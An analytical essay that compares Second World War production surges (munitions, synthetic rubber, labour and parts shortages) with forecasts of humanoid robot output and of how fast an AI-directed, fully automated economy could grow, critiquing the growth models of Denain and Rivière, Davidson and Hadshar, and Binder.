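Landon-Lane and Rockoff used monthly figures to test whether the plan caused the great rise in munitions output between 1942 and 1943, as many historians have claimed. They found that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Growth accelerated in most categories in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor. Of the main categories, only ammunition sped up again in 1943, and that was in February, before the plan's trial began. They also note that in the third quarter of 1943 the agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel allotments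 they received, a sign that the allotments weren't worth much. They suggest that munitions output was slow to rise mainly because plants took time to build, and then rose quickly when the new plants opened.

The timing rules out the plan as the cause of most of the growth. The plan may still have helped get metal to the right weapons, which total output doesn't measure well. Iron castings for trucks are some evidence in its favour. The plan didn't cover them, and the Board reported that unfilled orders for them piled up as they had for steel before the plan. But the Board was judging its own work, and foundries were also desperately short of workers, which may have contributed to the backlog.

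Landon-Lane and Rockoff also point out that the plan was less centralized than the scheme before it, contrary to the common idea that it brought stricter central control. The earlier scheme covered many more materials and required the Board to decide how much each manufacturer could buy, which was too much work for its staff. The new plan left most of those decisions to the agencies and contractors.

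### Parts and people

Parts also limited weapons production, and they were harder to plan than metal because the Board often couldn't tell where a bearing or a small motor would end up. Engine output closely tracked the supply of whichever input was scarcest. In early 1944 manufacturers could not machine enough crankshafts. Cuts in the aircraft programme freed some of the necessary machines, and by the end of the year pumps and engine-block castings had become the main problem. The armed services often went without spare parts to keep up the number of complete engines, and by the end of 1944 the shortage of spares was critical.

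The number of unemployed workers had fallen to 1.0 million by 1943. Robert Higgs, writing for the Independent Institute, estimates that the armed forces drew the equivalent of 22% of the prewar labour force during the war. Employers turned to women, whose employment outside farming reached a record 16.4 million in 1944. Women eventually made up about 40% of the workforce in aircraft plants.

The government could direct where mills sent their steel, but it had no power to assign civilians to jobs. In January 1944 Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law that would have given him this power, and Congress never passed one. Officials used weaker tools instead. The War Manpower Commission, which was responsible for labour supply, limited how many people less urgent plants could employ and sent job seekers to critical plants first. In May 1944 the Board banned most new civilian production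 in areas short of labour, and by December it was threatening to withhold materials from firms that exceeded their employment limits.

The draft took workers away from war production. In March 1944 the government cancelled deferments for men aged 18 to 26 unless an employer could certify them as essential. Foundries lost men they could not replace, because the work was hot, dirty and dangerous and started at about 65 cents an hour. Shipyards and aircraft plants in the same towns paid more, and under wage controls foundries needed official permission to raise pay. In 1944 officials approved more than 1,000 pay rises in foundries and forges, and the Army sent about 1,100 foundry workers back to their old jobs. Castings output rose by 20%, mostly because each worker produced more.

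Longer hours helped only up to a point. Tyre makers agreed to a seven-day week late in 1944 and set a production record. But the Board found that ten-hour days led to more absence, illness and accidents, and concluded that 48 hours a week was the best schedule for most work.

The shortage of workers was small relative to the industrial workforce. Each month in 1944, the most urgent programmes were short of 150,000 to 250,000 people, while manufacturing, mining and construction employed 18 million. Munitions plants shed a million workers during the year, yet output was higher than in 1943. The country was short of particular people in particular towns. When the armed services cut orders that summer, many women went home and other workers left for safer jobs. When the fighting in Europe worsened in December and orders jumped, plants could not quickly rehire them.

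### Synthetic rubber, an industry from almost nothing

Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, calls natural rubber the one strategic material the United States effectively could not source at home. Japan had cut off almost all of the supply by April 1942. The government could have built a larger stockpile, subsidised growers of American latex-yielding plants or developed a synthetic industry, but it had done little of any of these before Pearl Harbor.

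Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber. In August 1940 companies brought the government preliminary plans for plants that could make 100,000 tons a year, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide. But nobody had settled which type of rubber to make, by which process, or from which raw materials. The companies also held competing patents, which they pooled twelve days after Pearl Harbor. Early in 1942 Jesse Jones, the official in charge of the programme, admitted to Congress that the 400,000 tons due by mid-1943 would not be ready before the end of 1943. He had signed contracts for less than half that amount, Time reported.

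In March 1942 industry and government agreed on a common recipe for rubber, made from the chemicals butadiene and styrene. That summer officials banned further changes in technology so that builders could finish the plants they had started (Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*). Such a freeze gives up possible improvements to get output sooner. Aircraft makers never managed one because planes, unlike tyres, had to outfly the enemy's.

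The hardest choice was whether to make the butadiene for this rubber from petroleum or from grain alcohol. The first plan relied mostly on petroleum, but refineries also had to make aviation fuel, and the alcohol plants were ready sooner. Alcohol was meant to supply about a third of the butadiene but supplied more than three quarters of it in 1943.

The largest plant stood at Institute, West Virginia. Construction of its rubber units began in August 1942, and the first shipment left on 31 March 1943. Nearly 7,000 people worked there at the peak, in twelve-hour shifts, seven days a week. National output of all synthetic rubber grew as follows:

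| Year | Long tons | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,383 | – |
| 1942 | 22,434 | 2.7 |
| 1943 | 231,722 | 10.3 |
| 1944 | 753,111 | 3.3 |

Output rose 90-fold in three years, doubling every five and a half months, though the tiny starting point accounts for much of that speed. Growth then slowed sharply, and output of the main type rose by only 13% in 1945, according to PSLC, a website on polymer science. The time from the agreement on a recipe to large-scale production is a better measure of the delay. It was nearly two years, or more than three counting from the companies' first plans.

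In the meantime the country relied on its rubber stockpile and on old tyres. In 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee, led by the financier Bernard Baruch, found that there was enough scrap to keep the recycling plants running at full capacity for 18 months. It did not expect the full volume of synthetic rubber until 1944.

As synthetic rubber production grew, other materials ran short. The alcohol process pushed the country's demand for alcohol above its supply in 1944. Tyres also needed carbon black, a fine soot that strengthens rubber, so the Board planned 26 new plants to make it. Steel wire for tyres competed with wire for field telephones. Large tyres still needed some natural rubber, and the government's stock of it fell from a peak of 633,000 tons in 1942 to 96,000 tons at the end of 1944.

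### Which constraints gave way?

Money and authority worked within months when somebody else already held the missing resource, or when firms were afraid to take a risk. Aircraft makers signed contracts once the government took over the cost of new plants. Carmakers gave up their steel when the government stopped them from making civilian cars. In late 1943 the Board found half a million idle brass valves and put more than half of them to use. Chinese mask makers and General Motors' ventilator plant also drew on existing firms and skills. Each measure could work only once, because the idle valves and the civilian steel ran out.

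Machine tools, aluminium smelters, rubber plants and trained crews took one to three years however much the government paid, though money let firms build many plants at once. In the First World War, American industry typically took 12 to 18 months to get from the first order for artillery to quantity production, according to Cancian and colleagues, and the fastest phase at South Korea's Pohang steelworks took 24 months. Long delays also make it easy to build too much. In December 1941 the War Production Board's predecessor planned a huge expansion of magnesium production because it expected demand for incendiary bombs to cause a shortage by the following summer. Output peaked at 42 million pounds a month in January 1944, but the schedule for 1945 was only about 7.5 million a month.

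Other shortages lasted until the war ended. American mines did not produce much more copper, and natural rubber supplies could not recover while Japan held the plantations. With ten years instead of four, new mines might have ended the copper shortage, just as rising exports ended Japan's shortage of foreign currency after nearly two decades. The supply of people was even less flexible. Every government in these cases drew factory workers from the unemployed, households, farms, other industries or labour camps, but could not increase the total number of people available.

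## What do past production surges imply for robot output?

In an April 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière used past production surges to forecast robot output. They imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so buyers want almost unlimited numbers and manufacturers can raise all the money they need. Growth rates after earlier demand shocks point to 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, compared with about 16,000 made worldwide in 2025. A second estimate, based on factories and parts, is lower, with 1.5–3 million clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible.

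### From tanks to robots

For each of six shocks, Denain and Rivière compare the annual multiplier before and after. The last two columns follow from their figures.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio of multipliers | Ratio of logarithmic growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.80 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
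| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | – |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.70 | 1.7 | – |

Denain and Rivière give a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases, with Soviet tanks at the bottom and American fighters at the top. Synthetic rubber is far above that range. Drones are below it, although Denain and Rivière name them as an example of a shock within it.

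To apply the result to robots, they multiply a product's current annual multiplier by 1.4 and by 2.2. Output of quadrupeds, or four-legged robots, doubles every 10 months, so its multiplier is 2^(12/10), or about 2.3. A shock would raise that to between 3.2 and 5.1, which gives a doubling time of 5 to 7 months. (Denain and Rivière print 5 to 8.)

For humanoids, they assume that the current six-month doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027, when output reaches 200,000 a year and the shock arrives. A nine-month doubling time multiplies output by 2.5 each year, and the shock raises that to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years at those rates multiply output by 44 to 170, giving 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, which is close to their figure of 10–30 million.

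Much of that growth would happen without any shock. If output kept doubling every nine months, it would rise 16-fold in three years, to 3.2 million a year. The shock would multiply this by 3 to 11. The forecast is therefore at least as sensitive to the assumed trend as to the historical cases. With a doubling time of 12 months, the same shock would produce 4 to 17 million.

### Does a shock add growth or multiply it?

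Denain and Rivière's rule is only one way to transfer the historical result. Let m be the multiplier before the shock and k the factor by which the shock raises it. Then

ln(k × m) = ln k + ln m,

so the rule adds the same amount of logarithmic growth to every product, however fast it was growing before. One could instead assume that a shock multiplies the logarithmic growth rate by a factor r:

r = ln(multiplier after) / ln(multiplier before).

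For the tank and fighter cases, r runs from 1.6 to 4.6. Dividing a product's old doubling time by r gives the new one. The two rules have very different implications:

| Product | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 trend | After a shock, k = 1.4–2.2 | After a shock, r = 1.6–4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 5–7 months | 2–6 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 8–14 months | 7–21 months |
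| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 8–16 months | 9–26 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 10–20 months | 21–61 months |

The choice of rule matters most for robotic arms, whose output grows by only 9% a year. A shock would raise that growth rate to between 52% and 140% under the first rule, and to between 15% and 48% under the second.

Neither rule is convincing across the whole range. The second can't explain synthetic rubber or artillery shells, because any multiple of zero growth is still zero. It also predicts absurdly high output for products that already grow fast. With r at 4.6, humanoid output would reach about 70 billion a year by the end of 2030, or more than eight robots for every person alive. The first rule gives more plausible results, but at its upper end the multipliers are 5.5 for humanoids and 5.1 for quadrupeds. Both are higher than any in Denain and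 Rivière's table, including those for American tanks and synthetic rubber at the height of the war.

A third possibility is that a shock moves an industry to whatever pace its plants and suppliers allow, regardless of how fast it was growing before. Then the "after" column alone is the right guide. Applying the three tank and fighter multipliers to 200,000 humanoids for three years gives 1.4 million, 4.4 million and 18 million a year. This possibility seems more natural for a product that is already booming, because the boom has already attracted much of the money and urgency that a shock would bring. Six cases are too few to show which rule is right.

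### How good are the cases?

The six cases are also not fully independent. Four come from the same war, and three of those from the same economy, where tanks, fighters and rubber plants competed for steel and machine tools. Denain and Rivière also chose the cases knowing how they turned out. Their table includes nothing like the Stinger missile, for which a large rise in demand led to no new missiles for years. Their notes also cover satellites, weight-loss drugs and pandemic supplies, but as more distant comparisons.

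Several ramps started from very small bases. The United States made very few tanks before 1941, so the "before" multiplier of 2.57 for American tanks is hardly a normal peacetime rate. The result also depends on when the shock is dated. If it is dated to Pearl Harbor, the shock raised the multiplier for deliveries to the US War Department by a factor of only 1.2, because the main acceleration had already come with the fall of France.

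Denain and Rivière write that industries can sustain the faster rates for years while demand lasts. But in the United States, the annual multiplier for military aircraft fell from 3.2 in 1941 to 1.8 in 1943, even though the services still wanted more than industry could make. A forecast that applies the same high multiplier three years in a row leaves out such a slowdown.

Governments at war could also close car plants and ration steel, which a robot maker can't do. But a robot that could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost might attract far more money than any of these products did. Denain and Rivière mention both points and say it is unclear whether their cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robots. This is a fair assessment, so the range of 1.4 to 2.2 doesn't cover the real uncertainty.

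### Factories and reducers

The second estimate starts from what a robot maker would need. Denain and Rivière base their estimate of factory space on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant in the United States owned by the robot maker Agility. Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year there, and Denain and Rivière assume it achieves 60% of that. That is about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

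RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate assumes that output per square foot will rise at least 12-fold. The staffing estimate is less certain. Denain and Rivière expect 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, based on battery and car plants. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and with as many workers per square foot, the factories in the estimate would need nearly 800,000. Larger plants would surely need fewer people per robot, and even 800,000 is well below the 2.1 million who worked in the American aircraft industry at its wartime peak, so labour is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

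The scarcest parts are precision reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer is a set of gears that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, at the hips, knees, shoulders and other joints. For each part, Denain and Rivière calculate

ceiling = world output of the part / number needed per robot.

| Part | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Ceiling, humanoids per year |
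|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | – | – | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | – | – | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | – | – | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | – | – | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | – | – | 4.5 million |

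The ceilings assume that robot makers get the entire world supply, so the practical limits are lower. Dexterous hands would lower them further. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think designs like this could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Simple grippers may be enough, however, for early jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing. Cameras, bearings and batteries are no obstacle, because other industries already buy them in enormous quantities.

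Firms can make more reducers without the clean rooms that chip factories need, because the gears need micrometre rather than nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière expect existing expansion plans to quadruple output by 2030, and think a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids. But making 5 million humanoids a year would also take more than the current world output of every other part in the table. Denain and Rivière note that their supply figures for some of these parts are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little data.

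They also calculate the ceilings for humanoids and quadrupeds separately, although both need the same parts. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8–15 million a year by the end of 2030, and each one takes four planetary reducers. Building those as well as 5–10 million humanoids would take 62–120 million planetary reducers, 21 to 40 times current output, so the upper ends of the two forecasts are hard to reach together.

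Timing explains most of the gap between the two humanoid estimates. New factories take at least six months to build even in China, and far longer in the West, so firms would spend much of 2028 building them. If output grows at its old rate that year and accelerates only in 2029, the historical method gives 6 to 15 million humanoids a year instead of 9 to 34 million. That is close to the range Denain and Rivière get from reducers.

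Ukraine's workshops made millions of drones without purpose-built factories, but they relied on mass-produced Chinese parts. Small firms could probably assemble simple humanoids too, but they would soon run out of reducers. Denain and Rivière draw the same distinction between drones and humanoids, and expect drone production to respond to a shock much sooner. They consider 100–200 million drones a year achievable by the end of 2030.

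### Humanoid output in 2026

Newer figures fit the slowdown that Denain and Rivière assumed. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives the same total for 2025 as they did. In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) reported shipments of more than 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and projected over 50,000 for all of 2026. Shipments then passed 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), a Russian news agency report on Counterpoint's figures. The increase from the average quarter in the first half implies a doubling time of about eight months. If output doubles every nine months from there, it will reach an annual rate of about 230,000 at the end of 2027, slightly above the 200,000 in the scenario.

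Other counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids worldwide, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). A Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The highest of these counts is almost double the lowest. For AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, IDC counted 8,600 and Counterpoint 9,700. By its own count, AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total as of September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). This total fits Counterpoint's series well, though AgiBot cites Counterpoint for its market share.

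The demand shock has not arrived. According to Counterpoint, over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and training data collection, while manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) describes an industry that can already build robots at scale but has yet to prove that they work reliably and cheaply enough to justify building that many.

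Price will help decide whether such demand appears. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd starts from a cost of about $100,000 per humanoid and production of perhaps 10,000 a year, and assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production. Ten doublings, to about 10 million a year, would bring the cost down to $11,000. If costs fell by only 4% per doubling, the rate for American munitions after allowing for the passage of time, a humanoid would still cost $66,000. Some models already sell for under $1,600, but their makers designed them for companionship and movement, not industrial work.

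Market forecasters expect far fewer robots than Denain and Rivière's scenario. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which implies a doubling time of about a year. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 a year in China by then, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026), and has repeatedly raised its forecasts. The research firm Omdia thinks shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s, Fortune (2026) reports. These forecasts don't contradict that scenario's 10–30 million, because they don't assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. But they are well below the 3.2 million that a nine-month doubling time would give even without such a shock, so forecasters disagree about the underlying trend as well.

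Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They leave out superintelligent AI and mostly set aside robots that help build more robots, which they expect to matter only once many capable robots are at work. Their figures suggest that replacing assembly workers with robots would do little to raise the limit on output, because assembly needs relatively few people. To raise it much, robots and AI would have to shorten factory construction time or expand the supply of reducers and the machines that cut them.

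## Could AI-directed industry grow faster than any wartime economy?

The output of single products has doubled within a year many times, but no large, diversified economy has grown that fast. Equatorial Guinea's GDP per person grew by 18.6% a year between 1995 and 2010, according to Chang (2014), which was twice China's rate. Even at that pace, it took about four years to double.

The industrial explosion is the hypothesis that automated factories building more automated factories would break this pattern and make physical output grow at an accelerating rate. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) divides the process into stages by who builds the machines. At first, people and ordinary factories build them, as in every historical industrial expansion. Robots then do more of the work until they can maintain their own numbers, which after that either level off or keep growing.

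Forecasters who think AI could make industry grow faster than it did in wartime mainly assume that AI could direct production better than people did, and that robots would remove the limit set by the supply of workers.

### Could AI direct people better than wartime managers did?

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, compares its robot economy with production in the Second World War. In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where superintelligent AI plans production and instructs human workers through phones and glasses. Existing factories in the zones switch to making robots, much as American firms switched from cars to tanks and aircraft, but faster. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month.

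That would be a much steeper ramp than any in the war. If humanoid output reaches about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière assume, reaching 12 million a year by the end of 2028 would be a 60-fold increase. American tank output rose sixfold in its best year, and synthetic rubber tenfold. The comparison is loose because the scenario counts robots of many kinds, not only humanoids. The schedule is also very tight, since the zones seem to start around the middle of 2028 and Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months.

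Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar put numbers on the gain from better direction in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They estimate how much more people could produce under AI guidance before robots replace them:

| Source of gain | Factor | Basis for the estimate | Wartime record |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | Airframe weight per worker rose 4.6-fold in 40 months |
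| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average | Total factor productivity in aircraft plants rose by 40% in about two years counting aircraft, or 250% counting weight |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers move to physical jobs | Airframe plants' workforce grew 16-fold, but civilian employment rose by only 2.7 million in 1941–44 |

The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

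The wartime record makes it plausible that AI could bring large gains in individual plants. An AI watching two Soviet tank engine plants through cameras could have passed on the faster one's methods before a minister complained. AI could also have helped Ford's engineers find the gaps in the B-24 drawings, or shown American generals sooner that they had ordered more weapons than the country had metal to build.

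A tenfold gain across the whole economy is much harder to believe. The first two factors overlap, since the best firms are good partly because they employ good workers. Top firms also tend to have newer machines and better products, which advice alone can't give their rivals. Ten times the output needs nearly ten times the steel, electricity and parts, so mines and power stations would have to improve just as much.

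An industrial explosion would also require nearly every factory to change products, probably several times. Field found that such changes made wartime manufacturing less productive. AI might shorten the drop in productivity after each change, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from the wartime data.

A planner also needs information that people may not want to give. One reader, commenting on Forethought's podcast page *When will AI transform the physical world?*, argues that an AI could work out for itself what it takes to make a chair, but would find it much harder to learn what people want and what pay they would accept. Wartime planners had a similar problem with managers who hoarded bearings.

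Davidson and Hadshar don't say how long the tenfold gain would take. Output would double every 18 months if it took five years, and every three years if it took ten. The gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

### How fast could an economy grow without a labour limit?

If robots did all the work, factories could make workers as well as machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* and an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast such an economy could grow. He assumes that AI and robots can replace human labour but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

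His data are input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950, and was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners also used it to study how fast industry could mobilize again.

Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. If people consume nothing and the country doesn't trade, all output has three uses:

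x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Ax is what industries use up, such as the coal that goes into steel. Dx replaces buildings and machines that wear out. Bx is the stock of buildings and machines needed to produce x, so an economy growing at rate g must add gBx each year. The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady g that satisfies the equation, and only one mix of industries can achieve it.

With a single industry, the equation becomes 1 = a + d + gb, so g = (1 − a − d) / b. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires 75 cents of buildings and machines. Then g is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6 a year, and output doubles in ln 2 / 0.6 years, about 14 months. If people consume 40 of the remaining 45 cents, g drops to 0.067 and output takes more than ten years to double. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. Binder argues that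 investing much more would achieve little today, because the extra factories would have no workers.

His actual calculation covers 398 industries. These are the doubling times his growth rates imply, with each row adding a cost to the rows above:

| | Current plant hours | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
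| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

American munitions output doubled every 13 months between 1941 and 1944. In the middle column, before consumption, the whole economy grows about that fast, without taking workers or steel from anything else. Running machines at night also helps an automated economy more than overtime helped in the war. Wartime overtime raised output once, but an automated economy can keep investing the extra output, so its growth rate stays higher.

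In Binder's "economy", machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Comparing its size with today's GDP would mean little, partly because prices would change so much, so Binder measures growth in physical output. The economist Phil Trammell goes further in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, saying that real GDP "is not a quantity".

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar doubling time with a much simpler method. American manufacturing uses about two dollars of capital for each dollar of value it adds in a year, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. They shorten this to a year or less because automated plants could run day and night and AI could manage them better. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods assume that the capital of a fully automated economy would be about as productive as today's.

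Estimates of how quickly a robot pays for itself are weaker evidence. Binder values a robot's work at $260,000 a year, so one that costs $30,000 would pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a cost of $100,000 and estimates less than six months. Both figures are based on human wages, but the work would become cheaper as robots multiplied. They show how eagerly investors would buy robots, not how fast factories could make them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that outside investors could fund robots faster than the robots earned back their cost, so the speed of manufacturing would become the limit.

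### Would growth keep accelerating?

Binder's growth rate is constant because he holds technology fixed. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, which would raise the growth rate. They estimate from learning curves in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow. Taken literally, this pattern implies an infinite number of robots by then, so physical limits would have to end the process earlier. Davidson and Hadshar base their eventual doubling times of days or weeks on how fast fruit flies and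 rats breed.

Wartime learning curves give mixed support for this acceleration. At Wright's 20% saving per doubling of cumulative output, the labour needed per aircraft halves after about three doublings. But at the 4% that Lafond and colleagues found for munitions in general, halving costs takes 17 doublings. The 4% excludes improvement that came with time rather than with output, and AI researchers might make that kind of improvement much faster.

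### Why would the first doubling take about four years?

No country has the mix of industries that Binder's maximum rate requires, so it would have to build one first. In a simple version of the problem, investors put a share i of the existing economy's output into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate r. If it takes k dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the automated sector matches the existing economy after

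t = (1/r) × ln(1 + rk/i) years.

This example uses the round numbers r = 0.6 and k = 3. If i is 13%, roughly the share of GDP that the United States invests in physical capital, total output doubles in 4.5 years and again in another 1.8. Raising i to 40%, the share of output that went into American war production in 1943, shortens the first doubling only to 2.8 years, so growth still starts slowly.

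Binder's fuller transition model follows 71 industries. Machinery and metals double within months, because they are small parts of today's economy and can draw on much larger ones. Electricity takes longest, because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, and AI Frontiers gives about four years for electricity's first doubling and two more for the second. In his model, with plants running round the clock, the first doubling takes this many years:

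| Maximum share of output invested | No delay | Half-year average delay | One-year average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. A half-year delay means a typical project takes a year.

The fastest historical projects were about that quick. The synthetic rubber plant in West Virginia shipped its first product less than eight months after work on its rubber units began. Binder also cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 working days. He counts this as about six months, although it is nearly eight. But the fastest phase of the Pohang steelworks took two years, and Willow Run took longer than that to produce bombers in quantity. For heavy industry early on, a one-year average delay, corresponding to two years of construction,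 is at least as plausible.

The machinery forecast is harder to reconcile with the war. In the model, machinery doubles within months. American machine tool output doubled about once a year during the war, even though the government was desperate for tools and willing to pay. Tool builders lacked skilled workers, and robots could do that work. But the builders also needed precise machines to make other precise machines, and robots would not remove that need.

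### Could a country invest that much?

In Binder's model, if investment has no limit, more than 60% of output goes into new and replacement capital by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. No country described here has invested close to that much. China invested nearly half of its GDP around 2011, and the Soviet Union about a quarter of its output in 1937. The 40% that the United States put into the war went mostly into weapons, which don't produce anything. The rows for 50% and 30% are therefore more realistic.

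China's boom is the best test of what such high investment can achieve. Between 2000 and 2010, China invested roughly 40% of GDP and grew by about 10% a year, so each extra yuan of yearly output took around four yuan of investment. AI Frontiers estimates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which implies only about $1.20 of investment for each extra dollar of yearly output.

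A labor shortage can't explain most of this gap, because Chinese villages supplied factories with millions of workers. Some of China's investment replaced old equipment, and much of it went into homes, roads and railways, which don't make machines. Binder's economy invests only in what helps it grow, and its plants could run all night. Together, these differences have to account for a more than threefold gap.

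Private investors also can't hold down consumption as wartime governments did. Binder replies that competition could have the same effect. If two countries start equal and grow at his maximum rate, but one consumes half of what it could reinvest, the other will produce about twice as much after two years. This gives governments that fear each other a strong incentive to limit consumption. It is less clear that voters would accept this, since wartime populations put up with shortages to win a war they expected to end. In Forethought's podcast, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether this might give authoritarian states an advantage. Soviet history supports the idea that a dictatorship can force investment up, but the Soviet government killed many people in the process.

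Converting existing factories would help less than it did in the war. Car plants could switch to making robots, and robot output could rise rapidly from its small base, as tank output did. But most of a country's capital is in homes, shops, hospitals and plants that people still need. In Binder's model, allowing existing capital to be scrapped or repurposed brings the first doubling of energy forward by at most a few months.

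### Would a shortage of chips hold everything back?

Robots also depend on a longer and more specialised supply chain than tanks did. A Samsung engineer argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity only from 14% to 17–18%. That would shorten the doubling time from 5.3 years to a little over four.

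A leading chip factory takes two to four years to build. Its most important machines, which print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, come only from ASML and take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Silicon wafers then go through thousands of steps, which can take months. Engineers have to run real wafers to find out why some chips fail, and new factories have historically needed one or two years of such trials. Humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything except maintenance and repairs. The engineer is fairly confident about these bottlenecks but calls the growth figures a guess.

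Binder, commenting as djbinder, replies that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could make up for long lead times by expanding the chip industry. He and the engineer could both be right, because Binder is asking how fast an economy could grow once it has the right mix of industries, while the engineer is forecasting the next two or three years. Binder also admits that he hasn't studied chips in detail and that his tables may hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry.

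How fast AI-directed industry could grow depends heavily on how much computing each robot needs. Binder uses an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that matching a human brain takes about a thousand trillion operations a second. At that rate, a server with eight chips could run 30 robots, and ten million robots would need 2.7 million chips. But Carlsmith's range covers four orders of magnitude, and if each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, ten million would need about 270 million chips. Binder finds that making robots and computing both ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, before accounting for delays and consumption. He accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth a lot, though he expects these costs to fall quickly.

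The current AI boom offers an early test. *Semiconductor Growth Forecasts Are Fantasy … Correction Is Inevitable* (Nenni, 2026) reports that world chip sales in April 2026 were 106% higher by value than a year earlier. But TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts growth at only 11% in constant dollars and attributes most of the boom to rising prices. The two figures may not cover the same products or months, and a total for all chips can hide faster growth in those used for AI. Even so, extra spending seems to have raised prices well before quantities, as it did for European artillery shells.

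Other suppliers may respond faster if buyers pay enough. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that gas turbine makers together invest about $5 billion a year. An extra $100 billion from data centre companies for 100 gigawatts of generation would cover 20 years of that investment. The companies could afford this because power makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost. The essay suggests that labour might be the most acute shortage instead. An industrial explosion would also need human builders and electricians at first, because there would not yet be many robots to replace them.

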